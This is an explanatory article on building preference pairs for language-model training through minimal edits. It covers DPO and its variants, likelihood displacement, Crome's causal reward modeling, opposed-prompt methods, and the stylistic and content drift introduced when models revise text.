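All these results come from one 8-billion-parameter model released in 2024, and the headline figure is the best of 18 scores. Picking the maximum favours runs whose scores fluctuate a lot. CLAIR's lead over the judged pairs from the same model was 3 points on the June version and 0.6 on the August version. The June version has 988 questions, so each score has a standard error of roughly 1.6 points from chance. The averages over all 18 copies are less affected by chance. CLAIR's best average was 1.3 points above that of the judged pairs on both versions (2.93 against 1.60, and 4.39 against 3.06), so its advantage is probably real but modest.

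More than half of the 7.65-point gain came from the test's trivia questions, where accuracy rose from 34.3% to 49.2%. General-purpose pairs are very unlikely to have taught the model that many facts, so training probably changed its way of answering more than its factual knowledge. Accuracy fell from 43.7% to 39.0% on MMLU, another component of the test, which has exam questions from many subjects.

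The judged pairs did better on a second benchmark, AlpacaEval, in which a language model compares answers with those of a baseline model and a statistical correction is meant to remove the effect of length. The judged pairs from the same model gained 7.63 points with APO-down and 5.51 with APO-zero, while CLAIR gained 5.08 with APO-zero. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues trust this benchmark less because the judge has no known answers to check against, and because the correction may fail for a model whose answers are always long. The second reason doesn't explain CLAIR's lower score, because its answers had grown by 520 characters on average, more than those of the two models that beat it.

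The trained model wrote longer answers even though the reviser had instructions to make minimal changes and a filter removed the revisions whose length had changed most. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suggest that a developer could design the reviser not to add length.

CLAIR's prompt aims for clarity, correctness and engagement together, which is a further limitation for a developer who cares about one principle. A model trained on CLAIR's pairs may have learned any of the three or some mixture, and the benchmark scores don't show which. The experiments suggest that editing an answer gives a better training signal than replacing it, but they don't show that edits under one principle teach only that principle.

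### Which words cancel

DPO's weak June result with CLAIR invites the question of how it handles two answers that are nearly the same. A language model assigns probability to an answer one token at a time, so the log-probability of the whole is a sum. The loss compares two such sums:

$$\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)=\sum_{k}\log\pi_\theta(y_{w,k}\mid x,y_{w,<k})-\sum_{k}\log\pi_\theta(y_{l,k}\mid x,y_{l,<k})$$

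Here $y_{w,k}$ is the $k$-th token of the preferred answer, and $y_{w,<k}$ denotes the tokens before it. We use the same notation for the rejected answer $y_l$.

Take one sentence of the accounting answer, "Firms will still need accountants in ten years, so the degree will lead to a job", and suppose the edit changes only the second "will" to "should". The sums then have three parts:

| Part of the sentence | Preceding text in the two versions | Effect on the difference |
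|---|---|---|
| "Firms will still … the degree" | The same | The terms cancel exactly |
| "should" or "will" | The same | The terms differ, as intended |
| "lead to a job" | Different by one word | The terms are similar but need not cancel |

Because the opening cancels, training on this pair does not directly make those words more or less likely, which is one advantage of a small edit. The ending cancels only partly. To lower the loss, training raises the probability of "lead" after "should" and lowers it after "will". These adjustments largely offset each other because the contexts are so similar, but some of the learning signal still falls on words the edit did not change.

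The position of the first change therefore matters as much as the number of changes. The full clean edit replaces "Yes" with "Probably" at the start, so the two versions share no opening and every later word follows different text. The two versions of the Paris answer diverge after 15 words, well before the corrected number. A reviser that left the beginning intact and hedged later would produce a pair with more exact cancellation, although readers might reasonably prefer to see the doubt first.

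### How the preferred answer can become less likely

DPO requires only that the gap between the answers grow. In an earlier example, training doubled the probability of the preferred answer and halved that of the other, which lowered the loss from 0.69 to 0.63 with $\beta$ at 0.1. If training instead halved the preferred answer's probability and cut the other's to a tenth of what it was, the gap would be $\log 5$ instead of $\log 4$, and the loss would fall slightly further, to about 0.62. By this measure the second model is better, even though it has become less likely to give the preferred answer.

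Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement, because the lost probability has to go to some other answer. Their analysis shows why similar answers are prone to it. Let $g_w$ be the gradient of $\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$, which is the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises it fastest, and let $g_l$ be the gradient for the rejected answer. When a model trains on a single pair in very small steps, the log-probability of the preferred answer changes at the rate

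$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)=c\,\big(\lVert g_w\rVert^2-g_w\cdot g_l\big),\qquad c>0.$$

The first term is the effect of pushing the preferred answer up, and the second is the side effect of pushing the rejected answer down. If the two answers have unrelated gradients, $g_w\cdot g_l$ is near zero and the preferred answer becomes more likely. If the gradients point the same way and $g_l$ is larger, the side effect outweighs the first term and the preferred answer becomes less likely. For a near-identical pair, the two terms are almost equal, so small details determine whether the preferred answer becomes more or less likely.

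In each of their simplest experiments, Razin and colleagues trained a model on a single prompt with one-word answers. The prompt gave a statement and asked whether the model agreed with it. The table shows the largest falls in the probability of the preferred word, averaged over ten runs.

| Model | Preferred word | Rejected word | Probability of the preferred word | Words that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
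| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Variants of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Variants of "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Variants of "no", but also "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | Variants of "no", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |

The first row is harmless because lowercase "yes" means the same as "Yes". In the other rows, the two words were similar in meaning, and some of the probability moved to words with the opposite meaning. Razin and colleagues explain this using the vectors that represent words in the model. Training moves probability towards words whose vectors point in the direction of the preferred word's vector minus the rejected word's. When both words express agreement, the subtraction can remove much of the agreement and leave a direction that is mostly unrelated to it.

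The accounting edit looks worryingly similar. "Probably" and "Yes" both lean towards agreement, so a model trained to prefer the first might make a different mistake, saying "No" more often, instead of admitting doubt. This extrapolates from single-word answers to one repeated prompt. In a full answer, the rest of the text also affects the outcome, and a varied dataset might dilute the effect.

In a more realistic test, Razin and colleagues used DPO to train two chatbots solely to refuse unsafe requests. Each model wrote two answers to each request. The researchers marked refusals as preferred over other answers and let a reward model choose when both answers were of the same kind. For more than 70% of the requests, both answers were refusals. After training, the refusal rate on the training requests fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct,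 with similar drops on held-out requests.

### Similar wording and similar meaning

These results could be read as an argument against minimal edits. Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues made a version of that argument in *Smaug* (2024). According to Razin and colleagues, *Smaug* showed in controlled settings that pairs with a small edit distance can make the preferred answer less probable.

Razin and colleagues then tested whether edit distance predicts the problem in ordinary data. They sorted UltraFeedback pairs by edit distance, took sets of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking, and trained a model on each set. Edit distance predicted the problem poorly, since the preferred answers became more likely in almost every set and the few falls in likelihood were minor.

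A measure based on the model's internal representations worked much better. At each position in an answer, a model computes a vector, the hidden embedding, from which it predicts the next token. Let $H_w$ be the sum of these vectors over the preferred answer and $H_l$ the sum over the rejected one. The centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES score, is

$$\text{CHES}=H_w\cdot H_l-\lVert H_w\rVert^2.$$

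This score has the same structure as the formula for the rate of change, but with the sign reversed, so a high score predicts a fall in the preferred answer's probability. When Razin and colleagues sorted the pairs by this score instead, the ranking of the five sets exactly matched how far that probability fell, and the preferred answers in low-scoring sets became more probable.

In the refusal experiment, pairs with two refusals or two non-refusals tended to score higher than pairs with one of each. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the drop in refusals. Adding a term that rewards imitating the preferred answer also prevented it, but filtering raised refusal rates more.

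This is partly reassuring, because the model can represent two answers quite differently even when they share most of their words, if the changed words alter what the answer does. The pink-elephant experiment may be such a case, since the revised turn no longer mentioned the forbidden subject and DPO taught the intended behaviour. A principle about expressing doubt is harder to teach this way, because the hedged and unhedged answers recommend the same thing for the same reason.

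This is only partly reassuring, because the UltraFeedback pairs are independently written answers, and even the closest of them probably differ far more than a source answer and a three-word edit. For such an edit, $H_w$ and $H_l$ would be almost the same vector, and the CHES score would be close to zero. Zero is the highest possible score when the two vectors have equal length, so the most minimal edits would sit near the risky end of the scale.

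Length is a further complication, because pairs with high unadjusted scores often had a longer rejected answer, and pairs with low scores a longer preferred one. Complying edits tend to add words, so the extra text that makes an edit less clean may also help keep the preferred answer's probability up.

### Objectives that protect the preferred answer

If the trouble is that DPO looks only at the gap, an obvious repair is to penalise a fall in the preferred answer's probability. Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues proposed this in a loss they called DPO-Positive. Write $r_w$ for $\beta\log\rho(x,y_w)$, the scaled change in the log-probability of the preferred answer since training began, and $r_l$ for the same quantity for the rejected answer. The DPO loss for one pair is then $-\log\sigma(r_w-r_l)$, and DPO-Positive adds a term:

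$$L_{\text{DPO-Positive}}=-\log\sigma\big(r_w-r_l-\lambda\max(0,\,-r_w)\big)$$

The penalty is zero as long as the preferred answer is at least as likely as it was at the start. Below that level, it grows at a rate set by the positive constant $\lambda$. In the example where the preferred answer's probability halves and the other's falls to a tenth of its starting value, a $\lambda$ of 5 gives a loss of about 0.79. This is higher than the starting loss of 0.69, so training would no longer move in that direction.

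Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, argue that the repair is incomplete. The loss still approaches its minimum as the rejected answer's probability goes to zero, whatever non-zero probability the preferred answer has. In the same example, the loss drops below its starting value again once the rejected answer is less than one sixty-fourth as likely as before. A 200-token answer reaches that threshold when each token becomes only about 2% less likely.

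Cho and colleagues also criticise adding an imitation term to DPO. With common settings, that term has at least ten times the weight of the DPO term in raising the preferred answer's probability, and it may pull the model far from its starting point. A much smaller weight does not solve the original problem.

Their alternative, Bounded-DPO, replaces the rejected answer's probability in the loss with a weighted average of its current and original values. This average can't reach zero, so there is a limit to what training can gain by suppressing the rejected answer. For a single pair, they prove that the preferred answer keeps at least a fixed share of its original probability, provided that the loss never rises during training. With equal weights the share is one half. They report better results than with DPO or DPO-Positive, though their pairs were not minimal edits. (DPO-Positive often appears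 as DPOP, an abbreviation that *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) uses for an unrelated method, which adds a penalty on the reference model's own most likely answer.)

APO-zero drops the comparison between the answers and gives each its own term:

$$L_{\text{APO-zero}}=-\sigma(r_w)+\sigma(r_l)$$

At the start of training, $r_w$ and $r_l$ are both zero, and APO-zero changes the model in the same direction as DPO. The two methods later differ because DPO always gives equal weight to raising the preferred answer's probability and lowering the rejected answer's. APO-zero weights each change by $\sigma(r)(1-\sigma(r))$, which is greatest when $r$ is zero and shrinks as an answer moves away from its original probability. If $r_l$ has fallen to −3 while $r_w$ is still near zero, the weight is about 0.25 on the preferred answer and 0.045 on the rejected one, so the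 side effect of lowering the preferred answer's probability has mostly faded.

The training curves fit this account. On 100 held-out pairs from each dataset, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues found that DPO behaved at first like APO-zero and then, for the rest of training, like APO-down, which is designed to lower the probability of both answers. Even the best model trained with APO-down on CLAIR's pairs scored about a point below the untrained model. But DPO followed the same course on every dataset, including those with dissimilar answers. The curves therefore explain why DPO suited CLAIR badly, but they don't show that the similarity of the answers was the cause.

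Lowering both probabilities can be right when a model already writes better answers than the preferred ones in the dataset, because raising the probability of the preferred answers would make the model worse. Accordingly, APO-down was the best objective for the judged answers from other, mostly weaker models. The choice depends on whether the developer wants the model to produce the preferred answer or only to avoid the faults of the rejected one. APO-zero suits a complying edit by a strong reviser as long as the rest of the answer is worth training the model to produce.

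A less prominent result suggests that near-identical answers may also need to stay together during training. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues tried a version of APO-zero that treats the two answers as separate examples. The total loss is the same apart from a constant, but the answers no longer have to enter the same update, where their opposing effects on the shared text can offset each other. For CLAIR, the best June gain fell from 7.65 to 1.40 points, and the best August gain from 5.95 to 3.20. Separation made almost no difference for the judged pairs from the same model. However, KTO, which they also tried in both forms, did better on CLAIR with separated answers than with paired ones (3.75 against 2.15 in June). The pattern may be specific to APO-zero or due to noise between runs.

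Even with a suitable objective, training may not make the edited answer more probable than the original. After training on CLAIR's pairs, the model still gave the held-out source answers a higher absolute probability than their revisions. The gap had narrowed, but the source answers were the model's own and had been much more probable before training.

None of these experiments used edits under a single principle, so the risk for a pair like the accounting answers can still only be inferred. A developer can easily monitor it by tracking the probability of the preferred answers on held-out pairs as well as the loss, and by reading what the model writes when that probability falls. The drop is harmless if the model is replacing "Yes" with "I think so", but if it is replacing "Yes" with "No", the training has gone wrong even though the loss keeps improving.

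## Editing an answer so that it breaks the principle

A complying edit needs a source answer that breaks the principle, and current models often don't produce one. In Bell and colleagues' test on honesty, helpfulness and harmlessness, for example, the drafts almost never broke a principle. The same is probably often true for principles that win wide support in a public consultation, because developers already train their models to follow them.

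A reviser that receives a faultless answer may change it anyway. Suppose the chatbot's ordinary answer to the question about the accounting degree is already the hedged one, which begins with "Probably". If a developer asks for a version that says when it is unsure, the reviser may add a second caveat, and a model trained on the pair would learn that more hedging is better. The developer can instead keep the ordinary answer as the preferred one and ask for a violating edit, which becomes the rejected one. (Castricato and colleagues got their violations another way, by planning conversations in which the chatbot would break the rule.)

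In this example, the clean violating edit reverses the earlier complying edit and restores the flat "Yes" and "will". Real answers are rarely this easy to edit. If the source also contained the clause "though software may take over much of the work", the reviser would have to deal with "may". Changing it to "will" makes a new and alarming prediction, changing it to "won't" makes the opposite one, and deleting the clause removes information that the student could use. Unlike adding doubt to a flat claim, removing a hedge forces the reviser to pick one of the possibilities that the hedge left open.

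### Which answer the reviser wrote

There are three ways to build a pair, and they differ in where the reviser's text ends up.

| Construction | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | What authorship alone could teach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source answer and complying edit | Reviser's | Source | Write like the reviser |
| Source answer and violating edit | Source | Reviser's | Avoid writing like the reviser |
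| Two edited versions | Reviser's | Reviser's | Nothing, if both edits leave the same traces |

A reviser can make changes unrelated to the principle, such as adding a favourite phrase or tidying punctuation, and a model can learn these if they always appear on the same side of the pair. This did little harm in CLAIR, where imitating the stronger reviser was part of the aim, but it matters more when the pair is meant for training a model on one principle.

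A violating edit leaves the preferred answer unchanged. If that answer is the chatbot's own, training can't teach the chatbot to copy the reviser's compliments, although it may teach it to avoid some harmless habit of the reviser. But a chatbot that rarely breaks the principle gains little from learning to avoid violations. Pairs made this way are probably more useful for testing a judge or training a reward model, which has to recognise violations.

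If both answers in a pair are edited versions, the authorship cue largely disappears. Reber and colleagues compare such versions to cancel out rewriting errors. However, the second edit can fail, and neither answer is one that a chatbot gave unprompted.

A developer can also mix the first two constructions. If the reviser wrote the preferred answer in half of the pairs and the rejected answer in the other half, authorship no longer predicts the label. But mixing doesn't remove differences that depend on the direction of the edit. If edits that make an answer follow the principle add words, and edits that make it break the principle remove them, the preferred answer is longer in both halves.

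### Crome: improving and degrading one attribute

Crome, a method for training reward models, mixes the two constructions in this way. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) distinguish causal attributes such as accuracy, which determine how good an answer is, from spurious ones such as length, which merely correlate with quality in the training data. They name only the causal attributes, because nobody can list every spurious one in advance.

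They started from about 60,000 UltraFeedback pairs and used Gemini 2.0 Flash as the reviser. For each pair, the procedure is as follows:

1. The model reads the prompt and both answers, then names five attributes that matter for this prompt and gives them weights that sum to 1.
2. For each attribute, it lists five features that would strengthen or weaken it.
3. It degrades the preferred answer on one attribute at a time, and improves the rejected answer in the same way. This gives ten new pairs, each made of an answer and its edit.
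4. A judge passes an edit only if the attribute has changed noticeably and everything else is the same.
5. A reward model trained on the original pairs predicts the winner of each new pair. The researchers keep the pair only if the predicted probability is more than 0.2 away from the label.

In a worked example, the prompt asks for a table with two possible causes of global warming. The attributes are accuracy (weight 0.3), completeness (0.25), clarity (0.2), format (0.15) and conciseness (0.1).

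Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that an edit to one attribute can drag others along. A clearer answer tends to be longer, for example. They therefore add neutral pairs, in which two answers go under a new, unrelated question and the label is a tie. The two accounting answers might appear under "How do I get coffee out of a carpet?" Neither is any use there, so a reward model that scores one higher must be responding to something other than how well it answers the question. If $\Delta$ is the difference between the two scores, the loss for a tie is

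$$L_{\text{tie}}=-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log\sigma(\Delta)+\log\sigma(-\Delta)\big].$$

This is lowest, at about 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to about 1.13 when they differ by 2. Training adds it to the usual Bradley–Terry loss on the other pairs. (The combined equation in the paper has a minus sign before this term, which would reward large gaps and is evidently a misprint.)

The results suggest that what a reward model learns from the ties carries over, at least in part, to relevant answers. The model could have satisfied the ties just by learning to spot irrelevant answers, and gone on favouring length among relevant ones, but every version of Crome with neutral pairs outperformed the version without them. Srivastava and colleagues also tried making ties by paraphrasing an answer, and by rewriting the worse answer to match the better one in content. The unrelated questions gave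 the best results on RewardBench, a standard test of whether reward models pick the better answer. The matched rewrites did best on reWordBench, which applies changes such as paraphrases and typos that should not affect the verdict. The unrelated questions also require no new edit, which avoids the risk of a faulty revision.

The table shows the percent accuracy of reward models built on Gemma-2-9B-IT that read both answers together and choose one. RRM is an earlier method that adds pairs containing answers to other prompts.

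| Training data | UltraFeedback, held out | RewardBench | RewardBench, safety part | reWordBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | 74.55 | 81.22 | 77.48 | 59.97 |
| RRM | 75.20 | 82.54 | 74.70 | 64.68 |
| Crome | 74.02 | 87.84 | 87.14 | 72.71 |

On pairs like those in the training data, Crome is slightly the worst of the three, and it has an advantage only on the other tests. Its training set was about as large as RRM's, so size doesn't explain the difference. With reward models that score each answer separately, Crome's lead over RRM on RewardBench shrinks to 2 points, and it falls behind RRM on the hard chat questions. Crome also did better than the ordinary reward model when each picked the best of 32 answers. GPT-4 judged Crome's choice better in 44.8% of cases and the ordinary model's better in 21.9%, with ties in the rest.

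Some of the gain may come from the reviser's knowledge, since a model that can make an answer more accurate passes on facts as well as the contrast. Srivastava and colleagues repeated the experiment with a weaker reviser, Gemma-3-27B-IT, and still beat RRM, which they take as a sign that the causal method matters more than the reviser. But the lead on reWordBench dropped from 8.0 points to 3.2, and even the weaker reviser was three times the size of the reward model. The versions they compared also combined improved and degraded answers, so the results don't show how much the degraded ones contributed.

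A theorem supports the method by showing that the error in the learned reward grows only with the logarithm of the number of spurious attributes. The proof assumes that an edit flips exactly one causal attribute and changes no spurious ones, so it applies only to true counterfactual answers. The method includes the neutral pairs because real edits don't fully meet this assumption.

### Writing both answers at once

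A language model can also write an answer and its opposite in a single output, without an existing answer to revise. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) used this method in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* to build 7,560 pairs for 72 concepts, ranging from broad ones such as expressing autonomy to narrow ones such as using the word "hooray".

The prompt calls for two answers of under 100 tokens each. The first must show the concept strongly and have a structure that is easy to modify. The second must show the opposite while changing as few words as possible. In one example in the prompt, the concept is pride and the question is who helped with a project. The first answer contains "I drove the vision and execution", and the second replaces "I" with "they". The answers are 24 and 22 words long and share 19 words in the same order.

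Editing an existing answer would rarely produce that much overlap, because here the first answer was written with the second in mind. A learner also has little chance of telling the two answers apart by authorship, though the second is in effect an edit of the first to violate the principle and may still carry traces of that. These short, purpose-built answers are less realistic, however, because they leave out the qualifications and digressions found in a chatbot's ordinary answers. A model trained only on them may not apply the principle where it is harder to see.

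The prompt also calls for more contrast than a violation requires. An answer breaks the principle about uncertainty if it omits a doubt it should have expressed, but the opposite of expressing doubt is insisting on certainty, which is rarer and easier to detect. In the pride example, the second answer is modest, but it also credits the work to different people than the first does. Another example contrasts empathy with detachment in an answer about how long a breed of dog lives. The detached version drops the condolences and adds that environmental factors account for "15% variance", a new factual claim in a pair meant to differ minimally.

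Xu and colleagues use another technique that could sometimes make a violating edit unnecessary. Before generating the answers, they rewrite each question so that it invites an answer expressing a different concept from the target. When the target is pride, the new question asks which mentors or teammates gave support, so an ordinary answer would express gratitude. A developer could look for questions that a chatbot tends to answer overconfidently, then edit its answers to comply with the principle. The resulting pairs would contain the chatbot's real mistakes, but only for the kinds of question that lead to them.

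### Opposed prompts without editing

An older approach has the model answer the same question twice under opposed instructions, instead of editing an answer. In *RLCD*, Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023) used one prompt that encourages the model to follow a principle and another that encourages it to break the principle. They trained a preference model on the pairs, then used it to train a chatbot by reinforcement learning. On harmlessness, helpfulness and story outlines, this beat training on a judge's preferences, with data from models of 7 and 30 billion parameters.

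They explain that opposed prompts make the two answers differ more on average, so the label is more often right. This is sensible when the labels are noisy, but it makes the principle harder to isolate. *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* (2024) points out that the label can still be wrong, because a model may misunderstand an instruction or may by chance write a worse answer under the better prompt. Its method therefore adds a score, which the model computes for its own answers with the same pair of prompts.

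*Aligning Large Language Models with Counterfactual DPO* (Butcher, 2024) compares one-sided and two-sided versions of this approach, which correspond closely to the three constructions above. The model answers a plain prompt, the same prompt with a desirable instruction, and the same prompt with an undesirable one. DPO then trains the model on two of the three answers as if both had come from the plain prompt, so it learns the desired behavior without needing the instruction.

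Butcher trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on 1,000 examples for each of three tasks: leaving names out of news summaries, avoiding social bias (measured on BBQ, where higher is better), and avoiding adding unsupported information. The last column gives the score on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning, after the bias training.

| Preferred and rejected answers | Names per summary | BBQ | Factual consistency | HellaSwag |
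|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 4.37 | 61.7% | 92.4% | 81.8% |
| Desirable and plain | 0.20 | 59.4% | 94.4% | 61.4% |
| Plain and undesirable | – | 66.9% | 93.3% | 84.2% |
| Desirable and undesirable | 0.60 | 66.7% | 96.0% | 82.0% |

No version won on all three tasks. For names, the undesirable instruction was to include them, which the model did anyway, so the rejected answers added little and the improvement came from the desirable instruction. For bias, the undesirable instruction worked better because telling a model to answer with a subtle bias is more concrete than telling it to be fair, helpful and positive. Training on answers from the latter instruction made the BBQ result slightly worse and lowered the HellaSwag score by 20 points. Butcher concludes that negative examples are sometimes easier to generate than positive ones, and recommends the two-sided version when the model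 can follow both instructions reliably.

These were small experiments on one model, and the smallest differences could easily be noise. The 20-point loss is too large to be noise, and it shows the risk of collateral changes, since the preferred answers evidently taught the model something besides fairness. The same reasoning probably applies to expressing doubt, because removing every "probably" from an answer takes far less judgement than knowing where doubt is warranted.

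### How violating edits go wrong

An easy instruction can still produce a bad edit. The table shows a clean violating edit of the accounting answer and three invented failures.

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Clean | "Yes. Firms will still need accountants in ten years, so the degree will lead to a job." |
| Softened | "Yes. Firms will likely still need accountants in ten years, so the degree should lead to a job." |
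| Caricature | "Yes, absolutely guaranteed. Every firm will always need accountants, and only a fool would doubt it." |
| Unrelated error | "Yes. Firms will still need accountants in ten years because the law bans accounting software, so the degree will lead to a job." |

The softened version still expresses doubt, so the pair barely has the contrast that its label indicates. The caricature breaks the principle, but a reward model could reject it for being rude, and a chatbot trained on it would learn to avoid sentences it never wrote anyway. The last version misstates the law, so the learner could reject it for a reason unrelated to confidence.

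In Crome's worked example, the version with degraded accuracy is a caricature. Greenhouse gases "make the sky brighter", cleared land warms the planet because it "becomes smoother", and the two causes in the table "are really the same thing". A plausible error would have been more instructive, but the prompts require the reviser to degrade the attribute significantly, and further if necessary, and require the judge to fail an edit that weakens it only subtly.

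Crome's final filter partly compensates for this by dropping any pair where the first reward model already has more than 80% confidence that the source beats the caricature. But the filter also keeps failed edits, because a reward model will have low confidence when a "degraded" answer is no worse than its source. Based on Srivastava and colleagues' figures, fewer than a quarter of the added pairs passed all the checks, but the paper doesn't break down the losses by cause.

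In the same example, some edits changed more than the target attribute. The edit meant only to make the answer wordier also introduced a contradiction, saying in one sentence that cleared land reflects less sunlight and in the next that the sunlight is "reflected back". The edit for clarity deleted the explanation of how the gases trap heat and the example about forests, both of which are on the method's own list of features that make an answer complete. The judge passed nine of the ten edits in the example, including these two. A high pass rate from such a judge is therefore weak evidence that only one attribute changed.

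Human checking gives a better idea of how often pairs fail, but doesn't show how they fail. Annotators reviewed a random 20% of Xu and colleagues' dataset and passed 94.1% of the sample. They agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. They gave only pass or fail verdicts, so the 5.9% that failed could include caricatures, softened opposites or badly written answers.

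Making the edit smaller does not fully solve the problem. The same difficulty arises with counterfactual explanations, which are small changes to an input that alter a model's prediction. *Macro* (2026) notes that these changes must be both minimal and valid, and that the two aims may conflict. A reviser tends to soften the violation when pressed to change little and to exaggerate it when pressed to make it obvious.

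A reviser may also refuse, since developers train models not to mislead people and a violating edit can require misleading text. Srivastava and colleagues label their degrading prompt "Non-Safety", which suggests that they treated safety separately, possibly because of refusals. Discarding the refusals may bias the dataset. A reviser is more likely to refuse to write with false confidence about a drug dose than about an accounting degree, so the missing pairs would be the ones in which breaking the principle does the most harm. A developer should at least count refusals by topic, and could have people write the missing violations.

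## What else changes when a model edits an answer

The failures among the violating edits above came mostly from asking the model to break a principle. Models also make unwanted changes when they are only asked to revise a text. The two most detailed studies of these changes, both from 2026, used human writing. A chatbot's answer may already have the style that a model tends to impose when revising, so the numbers below may not carry over directly to pairs of answers.

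Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, used 86 essays that university students wrote in 2021 for or against self-driving cars. An expert commented on each essay, and the student then revised it. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku to compare how people and models revised with the same advice. They asked the models for five kinds of edit, including a general revision, a "minimal" revision and a grammar correction, both with and without the expert's comments.

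*Voice Under Revision* (van Nuenen, 2026) studied newer models but had no human revisers. It used 300 personal stories averaging 244 words, from sources such as oral histories, Reddit posts and written recollections. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each rewrote every story three times, producing 2,700 rewrites. The three requests were to improve the story while preserving its meaning, to improve it while preserving the author's voice and emotional tone, and simply to rewrite it.

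### Tone

Students who revised their own essays barely changed the mix of word types. The models made the essays more descriptive and less personal:

| Change from the first draft | Students | Models, "minimal" request | Models, general request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjectives | Typically under 5% | +40 to +87% | +57 to +90% |
| Pronouns | Typically under 5% | −31 to −56% | −40 to −60% |

Under the general request, the models also used 37 to 54% more words with positive associations and 24 to 38% more with negative ones. The students' revisions typically changed the use of each category of emotional language by less than 5%.

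The word "minimal" is misleading here. Abdulhai and colleagues describe the request as one for necessary corrections only, but the prompt they print is "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count." This asks for a rewrite and restricts only its length. The models' choice of words is consistent with this reading. The researchers compared word frequencies before and after revision using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two texts use the same words equally often and rises as their word frequencies differ more. The students' revisions scored around 0.2 to 0.3. Claude averaged 0.48 when asked to revise the essay and 0.57 under the "minimal" request, so it changed the vocabulary more under the "minimal" request. Because the prompt didn't tell the models to change as little as possible, the figures in the table don't show that models ignore such an instruction.

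Van Nuenen measured 13 markers of style, and each moved in the same direction in all three models. The table gives the average changes when the models were asked to improve the story and preserve its meaning.

| Marker | Change |
|---|---|
| Dashes | +325.7% |
| Commas | +66.6% |
| Diversity of vocabulary | +52.7% |
| Richness of vocabulary, based on words used only once | +32.7% |
| Emotion words | +14.4% |
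| Word length | +8.5% |
| Sentence length | +7.1% |
| Variety of three-character sequences | +3.2% |
| Function words, such as "the" and "of" | −8.4% |
| First-person pronouns | −8.6% |
| Share of the text made up of its 50 most frequent words | −11.5% |
| Concentration of vocabulary on repeated words | −19.9% |
| Contractions | −31.4% |

The figure for dashes looks extreme partly because the originals had so few, but the share of stories with at least one dash rose from 26% to 72%. Both studies found that models make writing less personal and more emotional in vocabulary, although the changes were much larger in the essays.

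To compare the requests, van Nuenen used Cohen's *d*, which divides the average change in a marker by a standard deviation. By convention, 0.8 counts as large. Averaged over the markers and models, the effect size was 1.11 for "improve", 1.16 for "rewrite" and 0.76 for a request to keep the author's voice. Asking to keep the voice made the effect 32% smaller than under "improve", but the markers mostly moved in the same direction, except for contractions and sentence length in GPT-5.4 and Claude, which reversed. The choice of model mattered more than the wording of the request, with averages under "improve" ranging from 0.60 for GPT-5.4 to 1.45 for Gemini.

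The request to keep the voice reduced the growth in emotion words and word length by about 55%, but reduced the loss of first-person pronouns and function words by only 10 to 15%. Van Nuenen tentatively suggests that such requests restrain what a model adds more than what it removes. They can also backfire. In one story about messaging a stranger online, Claude had instructions to preserve the author's voice but inserted the dramatic, literary line "Something inside me shifted".

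A model trained on pairs of source answers and complying edits could learn to write like the reviser from authorship cues such as expanded contractions and extra dashes.

### Length

The evidence on length is less consistent. In van Nuenen's study, GPT-5.4 and Gemini merged clauses and produced four or five fewer sentences per story, while Claude produced nine more. Van Nuenen attributes Claude's increase to splitting long constructions. But Claude's sentences also grew longer on average, so its rewrites must have contained more words, which splitting alone can't explain.

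Revision also has mixed effects on length when a model wrote the source answer. In Bell and colleagues' experiments, prompted revision lengthened one model's answers by almost three quarters and left the length of another's nearly unchanged. *Beemo* (2024) is a collection of model answers edited by both human experts and other models. The models' edited versions were generally shorter than the originals, while the experts' versions stayed long.

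*Beyond Refusal* (2026) helps explain why revision has no single effect on length. Its method has a model correct its own answers to remove sensitive content. Some answers became shorter because the model cut the offending passages. Others became longer because the method also has the model look for proof of its claims, and it added examples and references, in one case under the heading "For verification". The effect therefore depends on what the reviser has to fix and how it fixes it.

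Principles that call for explanations will tend to lengthen answers and those that forbid something will tend to shorten them, so a developer can't correct for length by assuming that every edit adds, say, 20%.

### Content

Changes to content are the most serious, because two answers meant to differ only in wording can end up giving different advice. In an example from Abdulhai and colleagues, Claude was asked to correct a student's grammar. The student had written that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons", so "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars". Claude's version deletes "perhaps" and states that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", but still concludes that America is not ready. The reversed reason no longer supports the conclusion.

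The researchers say that conclusions often changed, but they base this on reading examples and don't give a rate. The expert's comments probably caused some of the changes, because they covered claims, evidence and reasoning as well as wording. On the researchers' measure of change in meaning, the grammar request alone produced average shifts of 0.012 for Gemini and 0.013 for GPT-5 mini. With the comments attached, the shifts were 0.033 and 0.042, about three times as large. A model given only a narrow request can apparently stay fairly close to its source.

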